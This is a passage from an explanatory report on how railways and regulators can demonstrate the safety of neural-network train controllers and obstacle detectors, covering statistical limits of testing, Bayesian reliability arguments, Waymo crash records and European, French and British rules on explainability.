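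One failure does not prove that the network misses the target. Even if its true failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the target rate, it has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 30 million hours. But the railway is unlikely to leave a dangerous fault in place just to finish collecting those hours. It will correct the software, and the hours already collected will then apply only to the old version.

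### The limits argued in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that nobody could prove the strictest targets by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. They calculated that engineers would wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure if they tested a single unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

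Butler and Finelli also examined a common shortcut, in which developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the trend Butler and Finelli fitted to these figures, the developers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up early in testing, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find.

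Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability of at least *t* more clean hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the record alone gives only a one-in-two chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. One cited requirement is that a safety-critical processor for urban trains fail less than once in 10¹² hours. By the 3/*r* rule, the fleet of 1,000 trains would have to run without a failure for 500,000 years to show that a processor meets this requirement.

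A development method's past successes give only limited confidence in its next project. If the method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92 per cent. A supplier's first neural controller has no predecessors, so *n* is zero and the probability is 50 per cent. The formula also assumes that the projects are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

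One solution they discuss is to design the whole system so that no complex program needs such a low failure rate, as ATP does for the acceleration policy. In the earlier example, the ATO is allowed to trigger the ATP once in 1,000 hours. Showing that it does so less often would take 3,000 fleet hours without an intervention, or three hours per train. The requirement that is hard to demonstrate now applies to the ATP, which may fail in only one intervention out of a million. Showing this from its record alone would take three million successful interventions, so the case for the ATP has to rest mainly on its design and on proofs.

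Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and considered their main message still valid. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can realistically collect. They also accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. For example, 1,000 copies of a train simulator, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in 125 days.

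Evidence from simulation depends on the quality of the simulator. If it doesn't model fallen leaves, three billion simulated hours provide no evidence about how the control system performs on leaf-covered track. The simulator also needs a reliable way to recognise dangerous commands, or it will count failures as successes.

### What design evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a controller before it carries passengers. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with its safety record. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach in 1993, and Bishop, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have since developed a cautious form called conservative Bayesian inference. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots whose failures could be catastrophic.

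Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a controller has no dangerous fault. If it has one, she expects a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A controller without the fault is certain to run for a million hours without a dangerous failure. A controller with the fault has a probability of e⁻¹, or 0.37, of doing the same. After a million clean hours, her remaining doubt is

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.04

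Her doubt has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. After three million hours it would be about half a per cent. Another assessor who began with 50 per cent doubt would still have 27 per cent after the first million hours. Their conclusions from the same record differ only because of what they believed beforehand.

The 90 per cent must therefore come from design evidence, such as a proof that the safety filter works, test results and an independent review. It can't come from the running hours, because the assessor would then count them twice. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for the probability that software has no faults, and criticised standards that treat it as evidence for a specific failure rate.

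Strong prior confidence in an acceleration policy may be justified if engineers have proved that the systems around it block every dangerous command. It isn't justified for a detector whose developers already know that it will miss some obstacles. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts instead from partial knowledge, for example that an assessor is fairly confident that a network fails in no more than one demand in 10,000. It also warns that standard "neutral" starting assumptions, such as treating every failure probability as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

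The assessor's figure of 10⁻⁶ is also a weak point, because nobody can know the failure rate of an undiscovered fault. The conservative version of the method assumes the rate least favourable to the claim. If the claim is that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, that means a rate just above 10⁻⁷, because a rarer fault would meet the target and a more frequent one would probably have caused a failure already. With this assumption, a million failure-free hours reduce her doubt only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, and she needs about 7.5 million to reduce it to 5 per cent.

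| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Years for the fleet to support 10⁻⁷ | Years for the fleet to support 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| No prior view (3/*r* rule) | 5 | 500 |
| 50 per cent | 4.9 | 490 |
| 80 per cent | 2.6 | 260 |
| 90 per cent | 1.2 | 125 |
| 95 per cent | 0 | 0 |

All rows but the first give the time until the assessor is 95 per cent confident under the least favourable rate. In the last row, the record adds nothing because she was already confident enough before the first train ran. Moderate design evidence saves little time, while strong design evidence supplies nearly all the confidence needed. The Bayesian replies therefore leave the limits of 1993 in place and show how much of the confidence has to come from design evidence.

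The method is more helpful for deciding how quickly to expand a service. Suppose the fleet has run for *T* hours without a failure and the railway plans to run it for *T* more. Littlewood and Strigini's observer without an opinion sees a 50 per cent chance of a failure in that time. For the assessor with 90 per cent initial confidence, the chance is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever the unknown failure rate. A railway could therefore begin with ten trains and add more as it accumulates hours without a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues have worked out a form of this approach for self-driving cars, and that they call it confidence bootstrapping.

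These calculations treat every hour as an independent test, but a metro train repeats the same few dozen runs every day, so its millionth hour may add little new evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for doubt about that independence. Conservative confidence then rises with failure-free tests, reaches a maximum and eventually falls towards zero, because a very long series of successes may mean that the tests were too alike to reveal the fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this fall cannot happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. Its example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it is free of faults.

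### Which hours count

Standards allow suppliers to use a record as evidence under the name "proven in use". Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, derive the conditions from the Poisson model. The software must stay the same, and the surroundings must be typical of the intended use. The company must be able to observe every failure and must record each one. It must also record how long each unit was in use, excluding time out of service.

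Incomplete reporting weakens a safety record. If staff report only half of all dangerous failures, *T* hours without a report support an upper bound of 6/*T* on the failure rate, instead of 3/*T*. Some failures are also hard to notice. A late brake command may leave no trace on a dry day, although the same command in the rain would have taken the train past its limit.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and the railway standard EN 50129 treat safety records differently. The figures for EN 50129 come from its 2003 edition, which CENELEC has since replaced, so a supplier would have to check the current text.

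| | IEC 61508 | EN 50129 (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for SIL 1 | 1 million hours and at least two years, for SIL 3 and 4 |
| Basis of the figure | A statistical model | A recommendation without further explanation |
| Changes | Software and processor must be identical | Detailed documentation, even of minor changes |

The 300,000 hours come from applying the 3/*r* rule to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1. For SIL 4, where the limit is 10⁻⁸, the same rule requires 300 million hours. EN 50129's million hours support a rate no better than 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is also in the SIL 1 range. They cannot establish SIL 3 or 4 on their own, so they make sense only alongside the safety analysis that the standard also recommends.

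Experts do not agree on how far to trust the statistical model. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but another part of the standard states that very low failure rates are very difficult to demonstrate this way. Schäbe and Braband report that the annex containing the model was controversial and under revision in 2015. They defend the Poisson assumption, provided that assessors check the conditions.

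Two well-known cases from outside the railways show why the conditions matter. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had been used for about 50,000 hours when it first gave a patient a massive overdose, a sixth of what even SIL 1 requires. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket worked on all 116 flights but failed on the first flight of Ariane 5, which accelerated sideways much harder.

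### A software update

Suppose the neural network has run for 30 million failure-free hours and the supplier retrains it to save energy. Under IEC 61508, its count of operating hours restarts at zero. The 2003 wording of EN 50129 seems to allow more leeway for minor changes, but Schäbe and Braband take the strict view that even a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component.

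*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that such rules can keep developers from improving learned systems quickly. If the supplier issues an update every six months, the fleet runs each version for only three million hours, so no version's own record can support a rate below 10⁻⁶.

The strict rule treats a small change to a feedback controller in the same way, although an engineer can calculate how lowering *K*ₚ from 0.3 to 0.25 changes every command. Retraining may change all 67,585 weights of the network. Engineers can feed the recorded inputs to both versions and compare the commands. Where the commands differ greatly, the old record no longer applies. Small differences don't prove that it still applies, because a slightly different command soon puts the train in a slightly different state, and the recordings may not contain the states that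 follow.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, whose work *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarises, take a middle way between keeping all the old hours and discarding them. They let the assessor use hours from before a change if she has grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. Those grounds again have to come from design evidence, which engineers would find easier to supply for an adjusted controller gain than for a retrained network.

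### A new line

Now suppose the software stays the same but the trains move to a snowier line. The old record contains ten million hours without a dangerous failure, which supports a claim of fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Only 1 per cent of those hours, or 100,000, were in snow, so the bound for snow alone is 3 × 10⁻⁵. If it snows during 10 per cent of the hours on the new line, snow could cause up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour there, so the same record supports a claim ten times weaker. If the old line had no snow, the record would set no limit on the failure rate in snow.

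The railway can do this calculation only if it recorded the weather, gradients and load along with the hours, and knows which conditions affect the network. An engineer can work out that snow affects a feedback controller because it reduces grip, but a network may also respond to something nobody thought to record, such as the spacing between speed limits. Zhao's simulated network fell far behind schedule on an unfamiliar section, which suggests that a railway can't safely assume one line is much like another.

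*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving vehicle's record in old conditions can add to confidence in its safety in new ones. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the vehicle performs well, and 90 per cent confident that the new conditions are no harder than the old. After 200 failure-free situations in the new conditions, her confidence that it fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000 is 84.4 per cent if she ignores the old record. If she adds 1,000 failure-free situations from the old conditions, her confidence rises to 89.9 per cent. Further old evidence adds hardly anything and is less valuable than new evidence, because it cannot remove her doubt about whether the new conditions are harder.

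### A record earned under ATP

In this case, the trains have run for ten million hours without a collision, but the ATP had to intervene 10,000 times. This record supports a collision rate below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the ATO and ATP together. The ATO exceeded its limits once every 1,000 hours, so by that record it would be unfit to run without the ATP.

The interventions also test the ATP, which succeeded in all 10,000. This supports a failure probability below 3 in 10,000 per intervention. If the railway then installs a network that triggers the ATP every hour, the record alone supports only a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ failed interventions per hour, a thousand times the earlier bound. A supplier who reports only the absence of collisions leaves out how often the ATP intervened, which is needed to calculate this change.

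Interventions happen often enough to measure. At one per 1,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 trains has about sixteen a day. If an update doubles that number, engineers will notice within days, while a change in the collision rate could go unnoticed for decades. Engineers must still check what caused each intervention, since a faulty speed sensor can trigger the ATP when the network has made no error.

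### The record of driverless metros

Serious accidents on driverless metros have been rare. In one, in Yokohama in 2019, a train set off in the wrong direction, hit a buffer stop and injured passengers.

Accident rates should be calculated from train hours, because network length is a poor measure of exposure. Train hours can be roughly estimated from the 2,279 km that UITP counted at the end of 2023. If there is one train for every two kilometres of line, and each runs 6,000 hours a year, driverless metros run about seven million train hours a year. Ten years at this size without a catastrophic accident would support a rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That limit is more than forty times the European target of 10⁻⁹, so even a perfect ten-year record could not show that driverless metros meet the target.

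Pooling them this way also mixes trains from different suppliers, with different software and protection systems. A thousand hours without incident in Copenhagen do not prove that a program in Sydney is free of faults. The pooled record does support the general arrangement of automatic driving under ATP on a protected track.

Comparisons with staffed metros also need care because many driverless lines are new and have platform doors, which many older staffed lines lack. If the doors prevent people from falling onto the track, the driverless lines will have fewer deaths even if the two kinds of train drive equally well. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to compare lines with similar platforms and traffic, or the same line before and after conversion.

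### Waymo's record on the road

The best-documented record of learned driving comes from Waymo, an American company that runs taxis without drivers. Injury crashes on roads are so frequent that a car company can measure within months what a railway might need decades to measure. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, this is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 375 times the rate for drivers in the level crossing example.

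*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's latest peer-reviewed crash comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. The human crash rates come from police reports and are matched to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

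Waymo has since updated the figures on its website, using the same general method. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure works out at about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

The benchmark includes all drivers in these cities, whether drunk, tired or attentive. Waymo defends this as a comparison with the status quo, but *Streetsblog USA*'s headline on a related study calls the human standard "way too low" (Streetsblog USA, 2026). A comparison with sober and attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Insurance data allow one stricter test, a comparison with drivers of recent cars. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims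 than those drivers and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

Differences in reporting are a harder problem, because companies must report much smaller crashes than people report to the police, and people often don't report even crashes that cause injuries. Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward using a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, but the true share may differ between cities.

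The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only those crashes in the companies' reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 22 per cent of the 736 relevant crashes, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to Auto Service World.

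This result supports Waymo's claim, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of each crash. If they had kept twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 37 per cent. The result varied between cities, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Austin had 4 per cent more, but the sample there was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. It considers the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

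The record also covers a narrow range of driving conditions. Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's own comparison excludes motorways and includes little or no driving in snow. The company also says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for example, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do better.

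Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions in one record, because separate records would contain too few miles each. Under IEC 61508's rule for proven components, miles driven by an old version would not count towards a new one. The pooled figures are better evidence about how the company develops and releases software than about the version now on the road. To approve a release, Waymo evaluates the new version against the company's acceptance criteria instead of using the pooled figures, and it explains in a safety case why that process is sound.

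## What current rules require to be explained

A railway normally needs an authority's permission before a new type of train carries passengers, whereas Waymo largely decides for itself when a software release is ready. As of October 2026, neither European nor British railway law contained a general duty to explain individual traction commands. The rules mostly concern how a company built a system, what the system records and how well it performs.

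Some of these duties are easier to meet than others for the network that commanded 0.27 in the headwind. A duty to explain would require a reason for the 0.27. A duty to document covers the reward, the simulator and the tests. A duty to record means storing the train's speed, position and other inputs along with the command. To prove performance, the supplier might show how rarely the network triggers the ATP.

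### The French safety authority's four requirements

EPSF set out its expectations for learned systems in a discussion note of October 2023, which an internal working group wrote and which isn't law. At the time, neither French national rules nor the specifications for interoperable railways contained requirements on machine learning. But EPSF writes that nobody can authorise a system with learned components unless it meets certain requirements, so a supplier would be unwise to ignore them. Authorisation always covers a complete vehicle or fixed installation, never a model on its own.

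First, the supplier must demonstrate an accuracy level for each of the model's outputs within the scope of use. EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time. If a detector needs ten seconds to recognise a fallen tree, a train moving at 22 metres per second travels 220 metres in that time, and a correct answer may come too late to be useful.

EPSF uses the example of a model that recognises clear signals to explain where errors come from. Every possible picture of a signal can be thought of as a point on a map, where a border separates the pictures that show "clear" from all the others. Nobody knows exactly where this border runs, and the model may be too simple to follow it. The training pictures may leave out part of the map, such as signals in low sun. Training may also settle on weights that are better than all similar ones but not the best possible. More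 training pictures help with the gap in the map, but not with a model that is too simple.

The note leaves open how a supplier can show that its pictures represent the whole scope of use, and how many tests are enough. Boucault and colleagues also ask whether the output depends on the right characteristics of the input. This question makes explanation part of the approval, as in the earlier example of the orange vests.

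The second requirement is to monitor accuracy in service, because it can change when sensors age, a workshop fits a windscreen with a different tint, or the railway mounts its signals on a new type of gantry. Suppose 50 trains each read 200 signals a day and the approved model misreads one in 1,000, which is about ten errors a day across the fleet. If a new windscreen doubles the error rate, staff who compare the readings with the signalling records will soon notice.

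A local change is easier to miss. Suppose the railway puts two signals on a new gantry and the model misreads them 2 per cent of the time, twenty times the approved rate. If each train passes both signals once a day, the signals add only about two errors to a daily total that already varies by several. To find the problem, the railway has to count errors separately for each type of gantry.

Third, the railway must be able to reproduce what the model did in an incident. For now, EPSF takes this to mean that the supplier stops the model from learning before it enters service and that a robust recorder keeps the inputs for long enough. EPSF leaves open whether to record the raw sensor data, partly processed data or the exact inputs to the model. If the recorder keeps only the exact inputs, engineers can replay the model but cannot find a fault in the earlier processing of the sensor data.

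This choice matters little for the acceleration policy. Storing its five inputs and one command five times a second, with timestamps, takes about 0.6 megabytes an hour. An uncompressed high-definition camera that takes ten pictures a second produces about 220 gigabytes an hour. Compression saves space, but the usual methods change some of the pixels, so the model may give a different answer when the recording is replayed.

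Finally, people must have the skills and tools to examine the model's outputs critically. The time they have for this varies greatly. Specialists who analyse an event afterwards have time to call in outside experts. Immediately after an accident, a team has to find out quickly whether the model may have caused it, because the railway might then have to suspend every identical system. Staff who use a model's outputs in daily operation have to judge them on the spot.

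This requirement can't help staff catch every error, however good the explanations are. If a model that looks for cracks in rails raises a false alarm, a maintenance worker can inspect the rail, but if it misses a crack, nobody receives an output to examine. EPSF assumes that people cannot correct this second kind of error, so the supplier still has to show that it is rare enough.

### A black box in the description, a reason after a failure

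In the description of the whole train, EPSF lets the supplier treat the model as a black box and state only what goes into it, what comes out and how the train uses the result. A separate description of the subsystem covers the model's architecture and the reasons for choosing it, the training, the validation and the computer that runs the model, which must have the same configuration as in the validation tests. These descriptions explain the design but not individual outputs.

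EPSF expects more after an incident. Investigators first replay the event to find out whether the model failed. If it did, they must be able to understand why it gave that particular result, so EPSF expects the model to be at least locally explicable. By this reasoning, the model's result needs no explanation if the replay shows that the detector reported a person correctly and in time, and the brakes then failed.

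However, the supplier has to choose the model and the explanation tools before any accident happens, so this expectation affects every train with such a model, including those that never have an accident. EPSF also doesn't specify how faithful the explanation must be. This is a serious gap, because a supplier could formally meet the expectation with an unfaithful tool that misleads investigators.

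EPSF's requirements are mainly for supervised learning models that supply information, such as the presence of an obstacle, to a conventional program. EPSF leaves aside models that make the safety decision themselves, because it thinks they need more study. An acceleration policy trained by reinforcement learning fits neither group well, because it makes decisions but ATP keeps the train within its limits. The note therefore does not settle whether a railway must explain such a policy's commands. A railway could still choose to meet EPSF's reproducibility requirement, which would take very little effort for a network with five inputs.

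### The EU AI Act reaches trains indirectly

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed product requirements on "high-risk" systems. A learned system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. For products under the laws in Section A of the annex, such as cableways, the requirements apply directly to the companies concerned. Directive (EU) 2016/797 on railway interoperability is in Section B, and most of the Act does not apply to products under the laws in that section.

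The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the exception for Section B. The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk systems in these products. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under an authority's supervision, apply only to the extent that the law on the product has adopted the high-risk requirements.

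The connection to railways is *Article 106*, which has applied since 27 July 2026. It adds a paragraph to Directive 2016/797 on how the European Commission prepares the technical specifications for interoperability, the detailed rules for main-line trains and tracks. When the Commission adopts acts for this purpose that concern AI systems that are safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account.

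The duty therefore falls on the Commission. The maker of an obstacle detector has to comply only once the Commission has written corresponding requirements into a specification that covers the detector. The words "taken into account" also allow the Commission to adapt the requirements to railways. The requirements most relevant to explanation are in Articles 10 to 15.

| Requirement in the AI Act | Kind of duty | What it could mean for an obstacle detector |
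|---|---|---|
| Data governance and technical documentation (Articles 10 and 11) | Document | Where the training images came from and how engineers built and tested the detector |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Record | What the detector reported, and when |
| Information for users and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Explain, in part | Instructions and tools that help staff interpret a report |
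| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Prove performance | How often the detector misses a person within its scope of use |

Article 13 comes closest to a duty to explain. The organisation that uses the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A detector could probably comply with a clear message such as "person, 400 metres, high confidence" and a manual describing when such messages are unreliable. The article does not clearly require an explanation of why the network recognised a person.

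Article 106 applies to the acceleration policy only if the policy is a safety component. Under the Act's 2024 definition, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A supplier could argue that the ATO meets neither condition, because the ATP, the jerk limiter and the door interlock protect against its failures. The argument would be weaker without the limiter. These protections may therefore determine the policy's legal status as well as its safety.

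Article 86 of the Act also creates a right to an explanation, but a passenger who falls when a train brakes sharply can't use it to find out why the network braked. The article isn't among the provisions that apply to high-risk systems under Section B. It also covers only decisions about people made using the kinds of system listed in Annex III, such as those that judge whether someone may have a loan. Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure mentions road traffic but not railways, and Article 86 excludes that entry anyway. The passenger may still have a claim for damages under national law.

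Because of the difference between the two sections, the Act can impose direct duties for a learned safety component in a cable car that it does not impose for the same component on a train. National authorities already have to deal with this difference. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation supervises the market for AI in cableways under the Act and is preparing for possible further responsibilities for AI on railways.

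### Metros outside the directive

Directive 2016/797 does not apply to metros or trams, so requirements introduced through Article 106 don't apply to them. Copenhagen's driverless metro trains, for example, would not fall under a new interoperability specification, even one with strict rules on learned detectors. Annex III doesn't list rail traffic either, so a learned driving system on a metro appears to fall outside the high-risk category unless another product law covers it.

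Machinery law might cover some equipment around the train, such as powered platform doors. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, by the American law firm Cooley, explains that the 2026 amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. A learned safety component in such doors would therefore also have to meet requirements from its own sector's law, and most of the Act's high-risk provisions would no longer apply to it directly.

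Oddly, metros have a weaker link to the AI Act than main lines do, although they have far more experience of driverless operation. The gap may matter less than it seems, since national law already requires metros to show that they are safe. A metro company that wants to know what it has to explain must look at its own country's rules.

### Testing a new controller on a French metro

France has created a separate procedure for trying out new technology on metros and trams. A decree of April 2025 introduced an innovation file. The *Dossier de Gestion de l'Innovation* (2026), a guide by STRMTG, the French government's technical service for guided transport, explains what the file should contain. The procedure covers tests without passengers on a system already in service. The applicant must show that the tests will not make the system less safe for users or other people.

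Suppose an operator wants to install the neural acceleration policy in one of its trains and run that train at night. The file would describe the change to the train and list the hazards, such as the test train entering a track that passenger trains use. It would also set out precautions, such as keeping the ATP active, locking the points that lead to the passenger track, and checking the train before it returns to normal service in the morning. An approved independent body evaluates these precautions.

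The prefect, who represents the state in the area, has one month to check that the file is complete and then two months to decide. If the prefect asks for more documents, the second period pauses until they arrive. If the prefect doesn't answer in time, the operator is not allowed to run the tests.

Current rules mainly require documentation and risk control. For automatic driving systems, STRMTG may ask for the functional principles and the safety architecture, but the sections on hazards and precautions don't require the reasons behind individual commands. STRMTG assesses whether the precautions cover the risks the tests create, not whether the tests are worthwhile.

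The procedure could help a railway collect the evidence needed to support an opaque controller. In the earlier example, it took 3,000 hours without an intervention to show that the ATO triggers the ATP less than once in 1,000 hours. One train running four hours a night would need 750 nights, or about two years, and three trains would need eight months. The operator must still go through the ordinary authorisation procedure, including a full safety case, before using the controller in passenger service.

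### Britain's request for transparency

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety in Britain, does not plan special rules for AI. Three government ministers asked it in January 2026 how it would enable safe innovation, and it replied in May with ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). ORR writes that its role is not to regulate AI itself, but it wants to ensure that AI used for regulated activities remains "transparent, governable, auditable" and consistent with the law.

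The plan does not define "auditable", "governable" or "transparent". A supplier could make a neural ATO auditable by recording who approved each version and which tests it passed. The ATO would presumably be governable if the railway controlled every update and could return to the old software. It is less clear whether transparency would only require the railway to tell ORR that the ATO contains a neural network, or would also require it to give reasons for what the network does.

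One of ORR's own tools searches large collections of documents for evidence that ORR staff may have overlooked. ORR had it designed to show its working steps so that users can check its sources and reasoning, which hints at the kind of explanation ORR finds useful. This requirement is sensible for a search tool, which can show users the document it relied on. The acceleration policy has no such document, and a list of its multiplications would not be a useful explanation.

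ORR promised more detail in a digital safety strategy. Its *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) had asked companies in November 2025 to bid to develop the strategy. ORR's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026) scheduled publication for the end of September 2026, but ORR does not appear to have announced the strategy by early October.

According to the action plan, the strategy will require railways to manage digital risks in the same way as traditional ones. ORR also wants manufacturers to cooperate more closely with the railways that use their products. Cooperation matters for a neural ATO because the railway has legal duties for safe operation, while the supplier holds the weights and training records. A railway that buys the system without access to these records may be unable to answer ORR's questions.

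By the end of 2026, ORR plans to update its guidance on how existing law applies to AI, including the railway safety regulations of 2006 and the common method for assessing risk, which Britain also uses. A review of the regulations found that few people in the industry knew about the help already available. ORR will also report by the end of March 2027 on whether sandboxes or other new methods could help where its normal approach causes difficulties. Until the updated guidance appears, a British supplier can only argue from general duties. It can propose its own evidence but doesn't know what ORR will accept.

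### Traceability in the software standards

Railway software standards rarely use the word "explanation", but they require a related property, traceability, from each requirement through the design and code to the tests. Under EN 50128, developers had to show that any material that could not be traced in this way had no bearing on safety. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, keeps the same general approach.

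The following comparison uses three invented requirements for an ATO.

| Requirement | Feedback controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the target speed to within 1 metre per second | The formula and its two gains | One part of the reward, and all 67,585 weights |
| Stop within 30 centimetres of the mark | A separate stopping routine | Another part of the reward, and the same 67,585 weights |
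| Give no traction while the doors are open | One line of code after the controller | The same line of code after the network |

The network's requirements can be traced to parts of the design, but two of them trace to the same part. Suppose the railway wants trains to stop within 20 centimetres instead of 30. Engineers using the feedback controller change the stopping routine and mainly test stopping. With the network, they change the reward and retrain it, which may also alter how the train follows its target speed mid-run, so they must repeat the tests for every requirement the network fulfils. Traceability normally saves this work by showing what a change can affect.

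A learned acceleration policy can probably comply if the supplier treats the whole network as one component. The supplier would trace each requirement to the reward, the simulated training situations and the tests, and would keep safety requirements, such as the one about the doors, in conventional code. The individual weights would remain untraceable, but the supplier could argue that the ATP and the other protective systems prevent them from affecting safety. This approach fits an ATO whose software is classed as basic integrity, a level at which EN 50716 leaves the use of AI open.

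This argument doesn't work for an obstacle detector on an open line, because the detector's weights determine whether the train brakes for a person. EN 50128 advised against AI for software from SIL 1 upwards and required developers who used it anyway to give their reasons. Developers would find it hard to give such reasons today, given the unsolved problems that CENELEC's draft amendment lists.

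EN 50129 adds a system-level requirement that a safety case state the conditions it depends on, known as safety-related application conditions. Suppose the safety case for the ATP is valid only if the ATO triggers it no more than once in 1,000 hours. The railway that buys the ATP then has to keep to this limit. If a new network triggers the ATP every hour, it breaks the condition, and the ATP's safety case no longer covers the train. The railway needs to count the interventions to notice this, but it doesn't need to know why the network gave the commands.

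### Explainability as a requirement in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further by treating explainability as a separate topic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first guide to machine learning in December 2021, which EPSF lists among its references. EASA extended the guide in 2024 and opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025.

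In the 2024 guide, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. EASA separates the needs of pilots and air traffic controllers, who have to act on an output, from those of engineers, certifiers and investigators, who study the system before or after it is in use. The applicant has to identify who needs explanations and choose methods that meet their needs.

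A railway that followed this approach would have to plan its explanations much earlier than under EPSF's note. For the obstacle detector, it might decide that a remote operator needs to receive, within two seconds, a picture with the suspected person marked. An investigator might need to know which parts of the picture led the network to report a clear track. The railway would then have to test whether the chosen tools can provide these explanations. EASA's demand that explanations be reliable also addresses faithfulness, which EPSF leaves open, but a supplier would still need to agree with the authority on how to measure it.

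EASA's guidance is less helpful for the acceleration policy. The agency divides AI into three levels: assisting people, working in a team with them, and acting with much more autonomy. Its 2024 guide covers only the first two levels and does not yet cover reinforcement learning. A train that drives itself with no staff on board would belong to the third level. Aviation therefore has no ready-made rule that would require a railway to explain the 0.27 or set out how to do so.

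Some of the guidance would still transfer easily to trains. EASA wants systems to record the data needed to explain their behaviour after an incident. Before approval, the supplier has to work out which questions investigators are likely to ask and make sure the system records the data needed to answer them.

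## What investigators need to know after an accident

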